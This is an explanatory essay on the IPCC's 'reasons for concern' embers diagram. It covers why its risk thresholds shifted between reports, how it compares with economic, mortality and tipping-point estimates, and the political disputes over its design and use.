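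Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science and a broader literature explain most of the differences between reports. They say a full account of the causes was beyond the scope of their paper, so their conclusion is the informed opinion of people who helped make some of the judgements.

### Changed definitions

In the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001*, white meant neutral or small effects, good or bad, and yellow meant harm to some systems or low risk. Since 2014, the diagrams have used yellow only where researchers can attribute an impact to climate change. This stricter rule moves the colours to higher temperatures, and Zommers and colleagues think it probably contributed to the lower 2014 rating of extreme weather at low levels of warming.

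Adding purple changed how the bars look but not where red starts, so a temperature that was red in 2009 could turn purple in 2014 on the same evidence. The test for purple then seems to have become easier to meet. In 2014 every criterion had to be at a very high level, including irreversible harm and limits to adaptation. The 2022 definition no longer required every criterion, and it accepted persistent hazards in place of irreversible harm. Some of the fall in the purple transitions may come from this change in wording. The IPCC printed the 2014 and 2022 embers side by side in the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report, but drew connecting lines only between the midpoints of yellow and red, according to the figure's data record (IPCC (2025)).

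The examples counted within a category also changed. In 2009 the examples of singular events were ice sheets and the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards. The 2014 report added early signs of abrupt change in coral reefs and the Arctic, and the 2022 report also considered the Amazon forest. The 2022 report set the start of yellow at 0.7°C, partly because of coral bleaching in the 1990s. It based the start of red on ice sheets and the drying of the Amazon, and corals played little part.

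The oldest embers, from 2001, were also less exact, because the experts who drew them thought in bands a degree or more wide. Zommers and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small differences from that report. Rounding could explain a shift of 0.3°C since 2001, but not one of 3.5°C.

### A revised temperature record

Climate scientists have also slightly raised their estimate of past warming, after correcting biases in old measurements and estimating temperatures in regions with few thermometers. Marbaix and colleagues report that this revision would move the 2014 embers by 0.08°C.

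A higher estimate of past warming would raise the temperatures at which risks become high. If experts in 2014 judged a risk to become high at 1°C above the 1986–2005 average, they would have written 1.6°C above pre-industrial. If the world had already warmed by 0.08°C more than they thought before that period, the same harm would come at 1.68°C. A caption among the IPCC's *Back chapter figures* gives the example of 1.5°C. In 2018, authors reached that figure by adding 0.87°C of past warming to 0.63°C still to come. With past warming revised to 0.94°C, the impacts they described for 1.5°C belong at 1.57°C.

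Between 2014 and 2022 several transitions changed by roughly 1°C, more than ten times the size of the revision, and Marbaix and colleagues conclude that the revision cannot explain these changes. Reading old transitions off printed diagrams adds an error of about 0.1°C, and the 2001 baseline may be out by up to 0.1°C. Together with the revision, these errors would total less than 0.3°C even if they all pointed the same way.

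The revision does help to explain one of the rises. In 2022 the temperature at which yellow starts for the distribution of impacts went up by 0.2°C, to 0.7–1.0°C. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this partly to the new temperature record and partly to extra years of observations at higher warming.

### Changed authors

Each report has had a largely new team, so the authors and the evidence changed together. The 2001 and 2007 teams shared only two people out of nineteen, but this overstates the break between them. The *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts*, in which Marbaix's team and others collected the transitions from every report, lists in its references the people who drafted the 2001 summary that printed the first coloured diagram. Six of the fifteen people who wrote the 2009 update are on that list, including Joel Smith, who led both the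 2001 chapter and the update. Some of the people who moved the transitions to lower temperatures in 2009 were therefore revising their own earlier work.

The 2018 drop is harder to separate from the change of team. *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) checked the 2014 judgements against newer studies and confirmed most of them. Five of the seven lead authors of the 2014 chapter took part, so they were largely checking their own work. The 2018 special report lowered all five embers, and only one of the seven, Rachel Warren, was among its authors.

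The 2018 authors attributed the change to new studies comparing 1.5°C with 2°C. But so short a time seems unlikely to have produced enough evidence to move the start of high risk for aggregate impacts from 3.6°C to about 2.0°C, especially as economists still disagreed widely about the damage. The 2018 authors gave more weight to evidence on insects, shifting ecosystems and extinction. Another team might reasonably have lowered the temperature by only half as much.

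The Sixth Assessment offers a partial check. Its chapter on ecosystems has its own embers, which put high risk from the loss of tropical forest and permafrost carbon at 1.5–3°C, with a median of 2°C. The team for singular events also chose a median of 2°C. The agreement is encouraging, but the singular events team had seen the ecosystems result and cites it in support of its own.

### Were the early judgements too cautious?

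Experts who keep revising a risk in the same direction may have been wrong in a predictable way. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and a colleague, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make scientists fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real danger. Oppenheimer had helped to write the 2009 update and was a lead author of the 2014 chapter.

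Changes between reports offer a simple test for this kind of bias. A good estimate already includes everything known when it was made, so the direction of its next change should be unpredictable. If T₁ is the temperature in one report and T₂ the temperature in the next, the expected value of T₂ − T₁ at the time of the first report should be zero. A long run of falls would suggest that the estimates had been leaving something out.

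The table allows twenty comparisons between one column and the next. The temperature at which risk becomes high fell in twelve of them, rose in three or four (depending on how one reads the 2009 placement for unique and threatened systems), and hardly changed in the rest. Because embers in the same report share studies and often authors, these comparisons are closer to four independent observations, one for each revision. Two of the four revisions lowered the temperature for every ember, but four observations are too few to establish a bias.

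The explanations behind particular moves are better evidence, and for ice sheets they support the charge. Models that left out fast ice flow in effect set it to zero, so adding it could only increase the projected loss. The rating of unique and threatened systems points the same way. The 2022 report rated a substantial number of these systems as already at high risk in 2000–2010, at about 0.85°C of warming, while the 2014 report had rated the risk for the same decade as moderate. Either the 2014 report was too cautious, or the 2022 report applied a lower threshold for high risk.

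The attribution rule also makes the diagrams cautious, because the first colour change tends to appear only once research has caught up with the impacts. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies behind the distribution of impacts leave out extreme weather, so risks at a given temperature may be higher than the literature suggests.

However, the IPCC's 2014 report moved two embers to higher temperatures, which does not fit well with a steady drift downward. Early estimates also had to rely on projections, and observations of damage have since replaced some of them. The newer research also concentrates on low levels of warming. After 2014 scientists compared 1.5°C with 2°C in great detail, and the special report assessed only fairly low levels. Researchers who focus on that range will find most of their evidence of harm there, and nobody has measured how much this lowered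 the embers.

The case that earlier assessments were too cautious is therefore strong for ice sheets, reasonable for coral reefs and similar systems, and weak for the rest. Lowering the thresholds on every ember in advance because of the trend would be a mistake. Between 2018 and 2022, the start of red did not move for extreme weather, the distribution of impacts or aggregate impacts, and its lower bound for singular events rose from 1.0°C to 1.5°C.

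### The next revision

Chapter 2 of the Seventh Assessment Report's Working Group II volume, which covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, is due to update the reasons for concern under the outline that governments agreed in 2025. In October 2026, governments were still deadlocked over when the volume should appear. The dispute has centered on whether the reports should be ready for 2028, when countries hold their second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

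Marbaix and colleagues have suggested that the new authors cover the missing regions, since the Sixth Assessment's chapters on Asia and on Central and South America had no embers of their own, and assess each risk at stated levels of adaptation. They also suggest recording, for every transition, which harms it describes and why it was placed at those temperatures. The 2022 teams collected only some of these reasons, and in some cases nobody can now recover them without the experts' private records.

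## How the diagram compares with modelled and counted harm

Experts place the colours by judgement, so it helps to compare the embers with quantitative studies. Researchers have estimated the probability that climate change becomes dangerous, the economic damage and deaths from warming, and the temperatures at which particular ice sheets or forests might collapse.

The embers are easier to compare with modelled and counted harm if they are also expressed as numbers. Marbaix and colleagues have put every ember the IPCC has published since 2001 into a database, and anyone can search it and redraw the embers on a website. Almost 90% of the embers come from the Sixth Assessment cycle. Each entry gives the temperatures at which a colour change starts and ends, and newer entries also give a confidence level.

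### Averaging the embers

To combine embers, Marbaix and colleagues score the colours from 0 (white) to 3 (purple), with fractions for the blends. They leave the five reasons for concern out of their averages because those bars already summarise many risks, but the five bars make a convenient example here. The scores below are calculated from the transitions that O'Neill and colleagues published, assuming that the colour shifts evenly from the start of a blend to its median and evenly from there to its end.

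| Reason for concern | Score at 1.5°C | Score at 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Extreme weather events | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Distribution of impacts | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Large-scale singular events | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Mean** | **1.5** | **2.1** |
| **Median** | **1.0** | **2.0** |

The mean rises by 0.6 of a level over the half degree, while the median (the middle of the five scores) rises by a full level.

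These results depend on the equal steps between levels. If someone thinks irreversible harm is twice as bad as severe harm and scores purple as 4, the mean rises from 1.6 to 2.4. The median still rises from 1 to 2, because the middle bar only reaches red. Marbaix and colleagues rely mainly on the median for this reason. It shows only that half the risks are above a certain level, and a very high risk in one place cannot offset a low one elsewhere.

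The index was applied to 121 embers, leaving out those that assume high adaptation. The median risk goes from moderate to high between 1.5°C and 2°C in the regional chapters, and between 1.5°C and 2.3°C in the global chapters. At 1.5°C, about a third of the risks are at least halfway from moderate to high, and a little under 10% are halfway to very high. The regional figures are probably higher because a risk that is serious on four continents counts four times, while a single global ember can look milder if some regions are hardly affected. Giving every chapter equal weight barely changed the results.

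These ranges closely match two of the five main embers, those for the distribution of impacts (1.5–2°C) and global aggregate impacts (1.5–2.5°C). Marbaix and colleagues describe their check as partly independent and say some of the match may be chance. The match does suggest that the main embers are consistent with the judgements in other chapters. But both results come from IPCC authors who read much the same research and used the same four levels, so an error they shared would appear in both.

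Magnan, Pörtner and Duvat (2021) had already applied a similar scoring system to the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019 in *Estimating the global risk of anthropogenic climate change*. Their combined score doubles by 2100 if emissions fall fast and quadruples if they stay very high. Each extra half degree adds about a third to the score, and adaptation cuts it by about half. In the small example above, the half degree adds 40%, or 50% if purple scores 4. These percentages depend on the number assigned to each colour, so a fourfold score does not mean four times as many deaths or four times the cost.

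An average also hides a wide spread. At 2°C, the risks to ocean life range from undetectable for cold-water corals to very high for warm-water corals. About half of the world's regions have no embers, and nobody knows how including them would change the average. Averaging also can't add the effect of one risk on another if the original assessments left it out. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper calling for more research on catastrophic warming, gives the example of a cyclone that destroys the power supply just before a deadly heatwave. Separate embers for the storm and the heat would leave out the extra deaths among people who had no electricity for cooling.

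### The odds of passing into danger

An ember shows how bad a given amount of warming would be but not how likely the world is to reach it. Stephen Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea tried to combine the two in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (2005). They treated the temperature at which each of the five 2001 embers turned red as a possible threshold for danger, and raised the probability of danger by a fifth each time warming passed one. On this rule, the probability of danger reached 50% at 2.85°C above recent temperatures.

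They then compared these thresholds with probability distributions for future warming. Much of the spread in those distributions came from uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming when carbon dioxide doubles. In the 2004 paper, the chance of passing the even-odds point was about 45% with minimal controls on emissions and close to zero under the policy their model found best. The 2005 paper compared pathways that end at the same concentration of greenhouse gases. Those that overshot that concentration first were significantly more likely to cross a dangerous threshold, although the final warming was the same. The embers diagram doesn't show overshoot.

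However, the method is not an independent check on the embers, because it takes its thresholds from them. The same rule, applied to the midpoints of the 2022 transitions, gives a 40% probability of danger at 1.2°C and 100% at 2°C. The 100% means only that all five embers are at least halfway to red at 2°C, not that disaster is certain. Adding a fifth for each ember is also as arbitrary as the equal steps in the index.

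The more lasting contribution was to separate uncertainty about the climate from disagreement about what counts as dangerous. Research can narrow the uncertainty, but better measurements will not settle which harms are dangerous. The uncertainty is still large. Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC's best estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3°C, with an 18% probability of more than 4.5°C.

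### Money and lives

Economists measure the harm in a single unit, usually the percentage by which global GDP falls short of what it would have been without further climate change. O'Neill and colleagues compare several ways of estimating it. In statistical studies, researchers compare how economies fared in hotter and cooler years and project the relationship forward. In structural models, they estimate damage to farming, labour, coasts and so on, and feed it into a simulated economy where prices, trade and investment adjust. Meta-analyses fit one curve through the results of many studies.

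Estimates of the economic damage from warming differ widely. Statistical studies that O'Neill and colleagues give as examples put the loss from temperature alone at 10–23% of global GDP by 2100. Structural models give much lower figures. Those in the Sixth Assessment put the damage from 4°C of warming at around 5% of GDP, according to *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report that accompanies the book *What We Owe the Future*. Economists disagree even about the effect of today's warming, and some estimates show small net gains at low levels of warming.

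Much of the gap depends on whether damage lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that hot weather cuts a country's output by 1% every year. If the economy recovers fully each time, output after fifty years is 1% lower than it would have been. If the losses are permanent and accumulate, it is about 40% lower. Statistical studies tend to assume more persistent damage, and structural models allow for more adaptation. It is hard to tell which is right from a few decades of weather records, partly because people may respond differently to a slow change in climate than to one hot summer.

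O'Neill and colleagues therefore give no range, stating with high confidence that the estimates vary too much and are too hard to compare to identify a robust one. For the same reason, they publish no figures for the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. But they conclude, with low confidence, that losses could be higher than earlier reports suggested.

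Economic estimates and the ember colours differ most on how much warming makes global harm severe. O'Neill and colleagues count economic losses as severe if, year after year, they match or exceed those of the worst recessions in history. They expect this at roughly 4.4°C if people adapt very little. Yet the ember for global aggregate impacts is already halfway to red at 2°C. That ember also covers species, ecosystems and livelihoods, and evidence on these did most to lower its temperature thresholds. An ember based only on GDP would start turning red at a much higher temperature.

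Structural models can make warming look like a modest setback. What We Owe the Future projects that income per person will rise by several hundred percent this century despite climate change. If average income grew from 100 to 400, a 5% loss would leave it at 380. This is an argument against reading purple as the end of economic progress, and the colours alone don't convey it. But average income would barely change if warming ruined the world's poorest farmers, because they earn so little of global income. This is partly why the IPCC has a separate ember for the distribution of impacts.

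Death rates are easier to interpret than the diagram's colours, because a reader can compare them without knowing how anyone defined red. In a separate assessment of "key risks", O'Neill's team defined a severe effect on health as a lasting rise of more than about 2–4 deaths a year for every 10,000 people. Road accidents kill 1.6 per 10,000 a year, and Covid-19 was killing about 4 per 10,000 in April 2021. If emissions stay very high and poverty and inequality persist, leaving people highly vulnerable, heat could add up to 7 deaths per 10,000 a year by 2100, even after people adapt.

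### Tipping points and smooth colours

Some parts of the climate system may change abruptly once warming passes a threshold. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and models for 16 such systems. They gave each one a best estimate of its threshold and a range, so their method also relied on judgement. These are five of their estimates:

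| System | Best estimate | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | About 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | About 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning current | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | About 50 years |

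The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, lowered the estimated tipping point for coral reefs to 1.2°C of warming (range 1.0–1.5°C). Human-caused warming has already passed 1.2°C. The estimate fits the ember for unique and threatened systems well, since that ember starts to turn purple at 1.2°C, mainly because of coral.

For ice sheets, the ember is less alarming than the tipping-point estimates. The best estimate for the thresholds of both Greenland and West Antarctica is 1.5°C, but at that temperature the bar for large-scale singular events is still plain yellow. It is halfway to red only at 2°C. O'Neill and colleagues reply that thresholds for the ice sheets "cannot yet be unambiguously identified". In ice-sheet models, lasting losses from West Antarctica start anywhere between 1.5°C and 5°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues cite one modelling study that puts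 the irreversible loss of West Antarctica at about 2°C, which is closer to what the ember shows.

The Amazon estimates differ in the other direction. O'Neill and colleagues judge the risk of the forest turning to savannah as high from a median of 2°C, well below the best estimate of its threshold, 3.5°C. Both figures can be right, because a risk can be high when there is a real chance of a huge loss, even if that loss is not the most likely outcome. The range for the Amazon's threshold starts at 2°C. If the same reasoning applied to the ice sheets, however, the ember would start to turn red below 1.5°C. Uncertainty about the thresholds therefore does little to justify the yellow bar, because it is also a reason to worry sooner. The slow pace of melting justifies it better, although this depends on how much weight people give to harm that unfolds over thousands of years.

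A smooth blend of colour can also hide sudden changes such as tipping points. Suppose an ice sheet has a single threshold, which researchers think is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. The chance that the world has passed it rises steadily with temperature, reaching 50% at 2°C. Gradual shading therefore shows the researchers' uncertainty accurately, but not how the ice sheet behaves. The ice can survive if warming stays below the threshold, but crossing it commits the world to metres of sea-level rise. Readers could easily conclude from the shading that every tenth of a degree does about the same damage, when one tenth may do most of it.

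The IPCC partly accounts for abrupt changes by giving them their own ember and by treating irreversible harm as one of the signs of very high risk. Neither shows how much warming might trigger a sudden change. A list of thresholds with ranges shows this, and also that coral could be lost within a decade while the ice takes millennia. The list cannot show how much the loss of a reef or an ocean current would matter to people, which the experts behind the embers try to judge.

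Economic models do not solve the smoothness problem either, because many of them use a smooth curve to turn temperature into damage. Kemp and colleagues report that adding tipping points to a model raised its recommended carbon price by as much as eight times.

### Above 3°C

The scale stops at "very high", so the diagram cannot show a risk increasing further once its bar is purple. In the example of five embers, the mean score rises by 0.6 between 1.5°C and 2°C but by only about 0.3 between 3°C and 4°C, from about 2.7 to just under the maximum of 3. In the full database, more than a tenth of the risks are already at the top of the scale by 2–2.5°C.

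Some harms accelerate over the same temperatures. The ember for extreme weather is solid purple from 2.5°C upwards, but heat that once struck every 50 years comes about every three to four years at 2°C and almost every year at 4°C. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four biggest maize exporters, which supply 87% of the maize traded internationally. The yearly chance that all four lose more than 10% of their production at once rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C. The coloured bar has only four levels, so it cannot show growth within a level as a model can.

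Marbaix and colleagues accept that the embers have this limit. They explain that some losses have a maximum, since a species can go extinct only once. They add that total risk would keep rising after the worst-hit systems reached purple, because warming would begin to harm more systems and damage would spread from one system to another.

Kemp and colleagues think the problem goes beyond the scale. They define extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, and cite text analyses of IPCC reports that found such warming gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants. They blame the focus on the Paris targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist, and the IPCC's need for consensus. They call the reasons for concern the IPCC's most notable coverage of catastrophic outcomes, and use them to justify their own 3°C threshold. But none of the IPCC's fourteen special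 reports had dealt with catastrophic warming when Kemp and colleagues wrote, and they want one that does.

Other researchers disputed how neglected the subject is. In a response to the paper, Burgess and colleagues warned against overstating catastrophic risks as well as understating them. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues rejected the idea that researchers already study such scenarios enough. They argued that counting how often the IPCC's 2022 report used high-emission scenarios was a poor way to measure this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*, Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, said the paper was broadly right but had overlooked several global studies of very high emissions. He agreed that those studies mostly covered direct impacts and not the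 way one crisis sets off another.

Arnell's distinction seems right. Researchers have modelled the direct effects of 4°C of warming on crops, heat and rivers many times, and the IPCC uses that work in its embers. They know much less about how a food crisis might lead to conflict or the collapse of states. O'Neill and colleagues leave risks from such interactions out of the embers because the literature is so limited. Marbaix and colleagues find that about 15% of all transitions have low confidence, and that most of these are transitions to very high risk. They suggest this may be partly because research has concentrated on 1.5°C and 2°C. If a darker colour were added above purple, experts would have little evidence for deciding where it should start.

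Severe outcomes may not require 3°C, however. *Worst-case outcomes of moderate global warming*, the campaign group Scientist Rebellion's summary of a 2026 *Nature* commentary by Rachel Warren, describes new modelling by Bevacqua and colleagues. Climate models give different projections of how 2°C would affect crop-growing regions, crowded cities and fire-prone forests. The worst projected impacts at 2°C are more severe than the most likely impacts at much higher temperatures. An ember has one colour at each temperature, so it cannot show how far the worst plausible outcome lies from the expected one.

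## Arguments over the diagram inside and outside the IPCC

IPCC authors argued about the embers while drafting the first ones in 1999 and 2000, and governments joined in once they received the drafts. Most of the published history comes from the geographer Martin Mahony. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) examines where the design came from and what its colours suggest. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) follows the figure through climate science, policy and campaigning. For his doctoral thesis, which contains an earlier version of the 2015 paper, Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on the diagram, searched an archive at Harvard and read governments' comments on the drafts. He held most of the interviews in 2011, a decade after the first figure came out, and he doesn't name the speakers. The governments' comments were written at the time,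 so they are firmer evidence than the interviews.

### From traffic lights to embers

In 1990 and 1991, Dutch researchers published charts that graded warming and sea-level rise like a traffic light, in solid blocks of green, amber and red. Green changed to amber at 1°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and amber to red at 2°C. Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart, who published the 1991 version, wanted governments to adopt a target and urged them to aim for green and in any case to avoid red. The IPCC could not recommend a target, because its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

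The 2001 chapter team began with a simpler chart, which had one threshold of harm for every category of risk. According to Zommers and colleagues, early drafts covered only three categories, and the team added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts later. The team then gave each category its own thresholds and coloured the bars from green to red, like traffic lights.

They soon replaced the green with white. One author told Mahony that many people took green to mean "no risk", which the team did not want to suggest. Another also thought that green looked worse than yellow and red. But the published key still defined white as "no or virtually neutral impact or risk".

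An early draft of the figure coloured the bar for global aggregate impacts blue up to a degree or two of warming, because one economist on the team had found that a small amount of warming would bring net economic gains. A prominent study by another economist, William Nordhaus, found losses even from slight warming, and the team removed the blue because the studies disagreed. The final figure used white, which could stand for small gains or small losses, so readers could not see that economists had disagreed.

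The authors blurred the boundaries on purpose. One of them explained that they did not want the figure to work like an on-off switch, because they could not say "1.9 degrees good, 2.1 degrees bad". They ordered the bars partly for looks. Yellow starts at a progressively higher temperature from the second bar to the fifth, forming a rising diagonal.

One environmental economist said that the team "changed things to a bit more red than we actually had agreed on" because everyone was tired of fighting and assumed that nobody would take the figure seriously. Other interviewees called the placements extremely conservative. Interviews like these can show that fatigue and taste influenced the figure, but not that the colours were in the wrong place. Later teams had far more studies and put high risk at lower temperatures on all five embers, which gives little support to the idea that the 2001 team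 exaggerated.

The chapter carried a grey version of the diagram, laid on its side, because the IPCC did not print the main volume in colour. The coloured version appeared in the summary for policymakers, the short document that governments approve line by line.

Governments had by then commented on the drafts, and the two whose comments Mahony compares most closely raised opposite objections. A US reviewer called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and objected to any suggestion that it was good enough to guide policy. A German reviewer worried that the figure made the risks look too mild. The reviewer pointed out that corals were already bleaching and glaciers already shrinking, yet in a black-and-white copy serious effects seemed to start only at 2–3°C.

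### The missing figure of 2007

The next report, the Fourth, at first updated the five reasons for concern only in words. The draft sent to governments reprinted the 2001 diagram as a placeholder. Australia's reviewers found it helpful and asked for a new one beside it. The authors replied that they could defend their written discussion but implied that a new figure would have to wait for the report's overall findings.

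Much of the criticism at this stage concerned the whole chapter, which was about "dangerous" interference with the climate. One US reviewer wrote that it "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and should be removed unless the authors rewrote it. The United States supplied 39% of the 274 government comments on the chapter and 54% of their words. Other governments had some of the same concerns. France asked the authors to delete a sentence about ethical and religious arguments, saying that an IPCC report should deal only with scientific knowledge.

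Late in the process, a few American authors decided over dinner to propose an updated diagram. They had missed the deadline for the chapter, so they offered it for the summary for policymakers, which governments were to approve in Brussels in April 2007. Opponents could then object on procedural grounds, because the summary would contain a figure that the underlying chapter did not. Mahony and Hulme also report that some leaders of the working group objected to the five categories.

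The best contemporary record of the meeting is *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), a summary by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Germany, Austria and Spain asked for the diagram, and a small group working on the impact tables first saw it on Wednesday morning. On Thursday the governments agreed to leave it out.

Stephen Schneider, who led the chapter, gave a different account in his 2009 memoir, which Martin Mahony quotes in a blog post. He named four governments as the main opponents and pointed out that all four depended on fossil fuels. The two accounts compare as follows:

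| Government | Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2007 | Schneider's memoir, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Austria, Spain | Asked for the diagram | "Many from Europe" wanted it |
| Italy | Supported it as familiar to policymakers | As above |
| Switzerland | Called it too vague | Not named |
| United States | Asked for time, then proposed moving it to the later synthesis report | Opposed it |
| China, Russia, Saudi Arabia | No comment on the diagram recorded | Opposed it |
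| Canada, New Zealand, small island states | No comment on the diagram recorded | Wanted it |

The accounts broadly agree about the United States' resistance, which is consistent with its written comments and its effort in Brussels to delete a sentence linking the report to Article 2 of the climate convention. The evidence about the other three governments comes from participants' accounts. Andrew Revkin of the New York Times named the same four governments in 2009, in a sentence that Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* reproduces. He attributed the claim to more than one person ("they say"), but Schneider was one of his sources, so the report is not clearly independent of the memoir. The omission from the Bulletin proves little either way, because the Bulletin summarises the talks and some of them were informal.

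Schneider told Revkin that the four governments accepted the text but refused the figure because it was "too much of a judgment". He thought their logic was faulty, since the 2001 figure had been a judgement too. The reference to fossil fuels was his own explanation of their motives. The four did not always act together. Russia argued to keep the sentence about Article 2 that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete, and China's written comments had praised the authors for stating that science alone cannot define "dangerous". DeSmogBlog's *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007), a campaign group's comparison of the leaked draft with the approved summary, shows that both passages disappeared. Chris Field, a lead author of the chapter on North America, told the group that US officials had mainly insisted on solid support for each statement, and he thought this was appropriate.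 He called the interventions led by China and Saudi Arabia "inappropriate and unjustified". He was speaking about the summary in general, and the comparison doesn't mention the embers.

Mahony doubts that economic interests explain everything. He argues that countries also differ in what they accept as objective. American officials work in a legal and political culture where opponents contest every rule, so they look for numbers and try not to show personal judgement. German officials look for agreement among all interested parties and are readier to act on early signs of harm. This explanation fits the 2001 comments well but the French request less well, and it relies on unidentified reviewers who may not have been government employees. Economic interests and habits of argument could easily have pushed US officials in the same direction.

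The motives of governments also do not settle whether their complaint was sound. The authors submitted the updated figure to the journals *Nature* and *Science*, which did not publish it. Reviewers there, who had no obvious stake in oil exports, raised similar doubts. They criticised the figure as subjective and wanted to be able to trace each decision. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2009, and the IPCC brought the embers back in 2014.

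Grist draws a more cheerful lesson from the episode, arguing that readers can trust the findings that remain because a few unwilling governments can keep a finding out. This is a reason to trust that a summary doesn't exaggerate, but it also means that a finding's omission is not a sign of weak evidence.

### What critics say about the design

Mahony and Hulme argue that the colours convey a sense of danger. People in Western cultures have long associated red with fear and violence as well as heat. As the red creeps down towards the present, they write, a reader can sense "walking powerlessly into the red heat". They compare the figure to an expressionist painting, which aims to express a feeling more than to show how a thing looks. Greenpeace Australia treated the colours as a sign of danger in 2009, when it invited readers to run a finger along the line for 3°C and told them that current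 policy put the world "well and truly in the danger zone", although the IPCC had marked no level as dangerous.

The 2001 authors could reply that no choice of colour is neutral. Readers would have taken green to mean that some warming was safe, and a German reviewer had found the grey version too reassuring. One of them said the figure was meant to grab people's attention and focus their minds on the issues. Schneider may have conceded more than he intended when he wrote that words are "less powerful than a colourful, iconic chart". If the colours only repeated the text, governments would have had little reason to accept the text and refuse the figure. The critics seem right that colour adds force. It would take experiments, not a historian's reading of the figure, to show whether colour makes readers more worried than the evidence warrants.

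Mahony and Hulme cite another objection, made by the geographer Diana Liverman in 2009, that the diagram passes over the complicated geography of climate impacts to present a single global picture. The ember for the distribution of impacts partly answers this, but its colour can show only that the harm is uneven, not who suffers it. A better answer is to draw more embers. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe published a version for the United States, with a sixth bar for national security that he prepared with the Department of Defense. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, showed Yohe's paper to President Obama. IPCC authors have since drawn embers for many regions. Mahony suggests that local versions may also win trust more easily, because their authors can address a particular government's concerns.

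The longest-lasting objection is that the figure presents value judgements as findings. The 2001 chapter left others to decide which risks were acceptable, yet one of its authors described the work to Mahony as looking at the evidence "and then using value judgements". Mahony and Hulme add that outsiders could not see how those judgements were made, because the colours do not show the studies behind them. Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea then treated the colours as data. Although the shading was deliberately vague, they calculated the odds of dangerous warming from the exact temperatures at which the bars turned red, and called those points a "consensus estimate" of danger.

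The 2007 chapter contains a smaller example of the same problem. A draft graph showed the chance of passing 2°C and labelled that level as the European Union's definition of dangerous interference. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political judgement as well as a scientific one. The final graph kept the line but called it a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", which is the same temperature measured from 1990. The new label removed the political reference, but the reason for including the line had not changed.

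Defenders of the embers reply that any summary of so much research involves judgement, including a summary in words. Mahony and Hulme agree that a perfectly objective assessment is impossible, and say the authors were right to admit it. They think the diagram works well as a rough guide to the temperatures at which danger might begin, but less well as a representation, because it is unclear exactly what the colours represent. Zommers and colleagues, several of whom helped to draw the embers, acknowledge that the lack of explanation of methods in the early reports may have undermined confidence in the diagrams. The private estimates and published criteria of later reports largely fix this problem, although they can only document the value judgements, not remove them.

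Governments argued over this boundary again when they approved the 2014 version, disagreeing about whether to draw lines across the embers at policy targets such as 1.5°C and 2°C. Their competing preferences crowded the figure, and the United Kingdom eventually proposed removing all the dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

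## The diagram's part in the 1.5°C goal

The policy lines that governments argued over in the 2014 figure came from the climate negotiations. The 2°C limit is older than the embers, since Vellinga and Swart's traffic-light chart turned red at 2°C in 1991. Governments could not agree on the limit in Copenhagen in 2009. Delegates there debated a political accord for 13 hours and then agreed only to "take note" of it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). Governments adopted the limit a year later in Cancún. The ecologist Andreas Fischlin recalls in *A new science-policy interface* (2016) that they accepted it only on condition that they would review it periodically.

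The Cancún text, reprinted in UNFCCC's *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2017), set the 2°C limit. In the same paragraph, governments recognised the need to consider strengthening it, "including in relation to a global average temperature rise of 1.5 °C", which small island states had pressed for. Governments cited the Fourth Assessment Report as scientific evidence that deep cuts in emissions were needed. They had left the embers out of that report, so the diagram had no visible part in the 2°C limit. Both numbers were in the official texts four years before the IPCC published the embers again.

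### The dialogue of 2013–2015

Governments scheduled the first review for 2013–2015. To bring science into it, they set up the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings where negotiators could question scientists directly. Fischlin and Zou Ji of China co-facilitated the dialogue and gave their account of it in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

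Between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations, and another 20 joined the discussions. Delegates asked about 260 questions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, so delegates heard the embers explained largely by people from the organisation that had drawn them. The other experts represented bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and regional agencies from the Pacific, the Caribbean and the Arctic.

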